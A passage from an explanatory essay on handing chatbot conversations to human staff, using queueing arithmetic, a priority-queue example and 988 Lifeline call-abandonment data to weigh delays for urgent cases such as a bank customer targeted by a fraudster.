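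It would also have to decide whether those officers should have other duties. The Alibaba researchers suggest that dedicated supervisors might step in sooner, but would spend all day with upset customers and gradually lose touch with ordinary service work. Mixed roles avoid some of these problems, and in the experiment they improved the chats that people handled themselves.

### How extra handoffs delay urgent cases

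The strongest objection to more handoffs is that they lengthen the wait for the people who most need help. Waiting times rise steeply as staff approach full capacity. In a standard queueing model with one officer, random arrivals and an average handling time of ten minutes, customers wait an average of 40 minutes if the officer is busy 80% of the time, 90 minutes at 90%, and 190 minutes at 95%. A bank that made its chatbot slightly more cautious could therefore double the wait for everyone, including a customer who is dealing with a fraudster.

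Many people who call the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline give up before they reach anyone. The line received about 1.8 million calls in the four months before an August 2023 trial. *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, from the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, reports that callers abandoned 44% of these before being routed to a call centre, and 11% of the rest while waiting for a counsellor. Only about half of the calls therefore reached a person (0.56 × 0.89). Local capacity also varied widely. KFF, a health policy organisation, reports that the share of calls answered in the caller's own state in spring 2023 ranged from 55% in Alabama to 98% in Mississippi.

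A priority queue is the best reply to the objection. Suppose the officer is busy 90% of the time and one customer in nine goes to the front of the queue. In the same model, those customers wait ten minutes on average instead of 90, while everyone else waits 100. But if the software fails to recognise the bank customer's case as urgent, she waits ten minutes longer than she would without the priority queue. Priority also works only if the bank doesn't mark every alarm as urgent.

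Call-backs let people leave the queue without losing their place, which suits someone with a question about a fee. They are much riskier in an emergency, as the low contact rates in the Sona study suggest. They would work especially badly for the bank customer, who is already on the phone with a man claiming to be from the fraud team. A second caller making the same claim would seem no more genuine than the first, and the fraudster could tell her to ignore the call. The bank would do better to keep her in its app, where she has already logged in, and hold her payments until an officer joins the chat.

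Telling people how long they will wait takes little effort, and one of the Sona participants asked for it. The 988 trial tested a related change by randomly assigning callers to the old recorded messages or to new ones that were shorter, clearer about the process and more conversational, with calmer music. Among 393,789 calls, the new version raised the share that reached a counsellor by 0.7 percentage points. The effect is small, but OES estimates that it would connect another 36,000 calls a year. The trial did not test a stated waiting time, which could also lead some people to hang up if the wait is long.

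The new messages also led about four percentage points more callers to press 1 for the veterans' line, and some of them may not have been veterans. People under stress can easily misunderstand a recorded message, so the bank should put the most important instruction first. While the customer waits, her screen could show an instruction to hang up on the caller and send no money, followed by the number of minutes until an officer joins.
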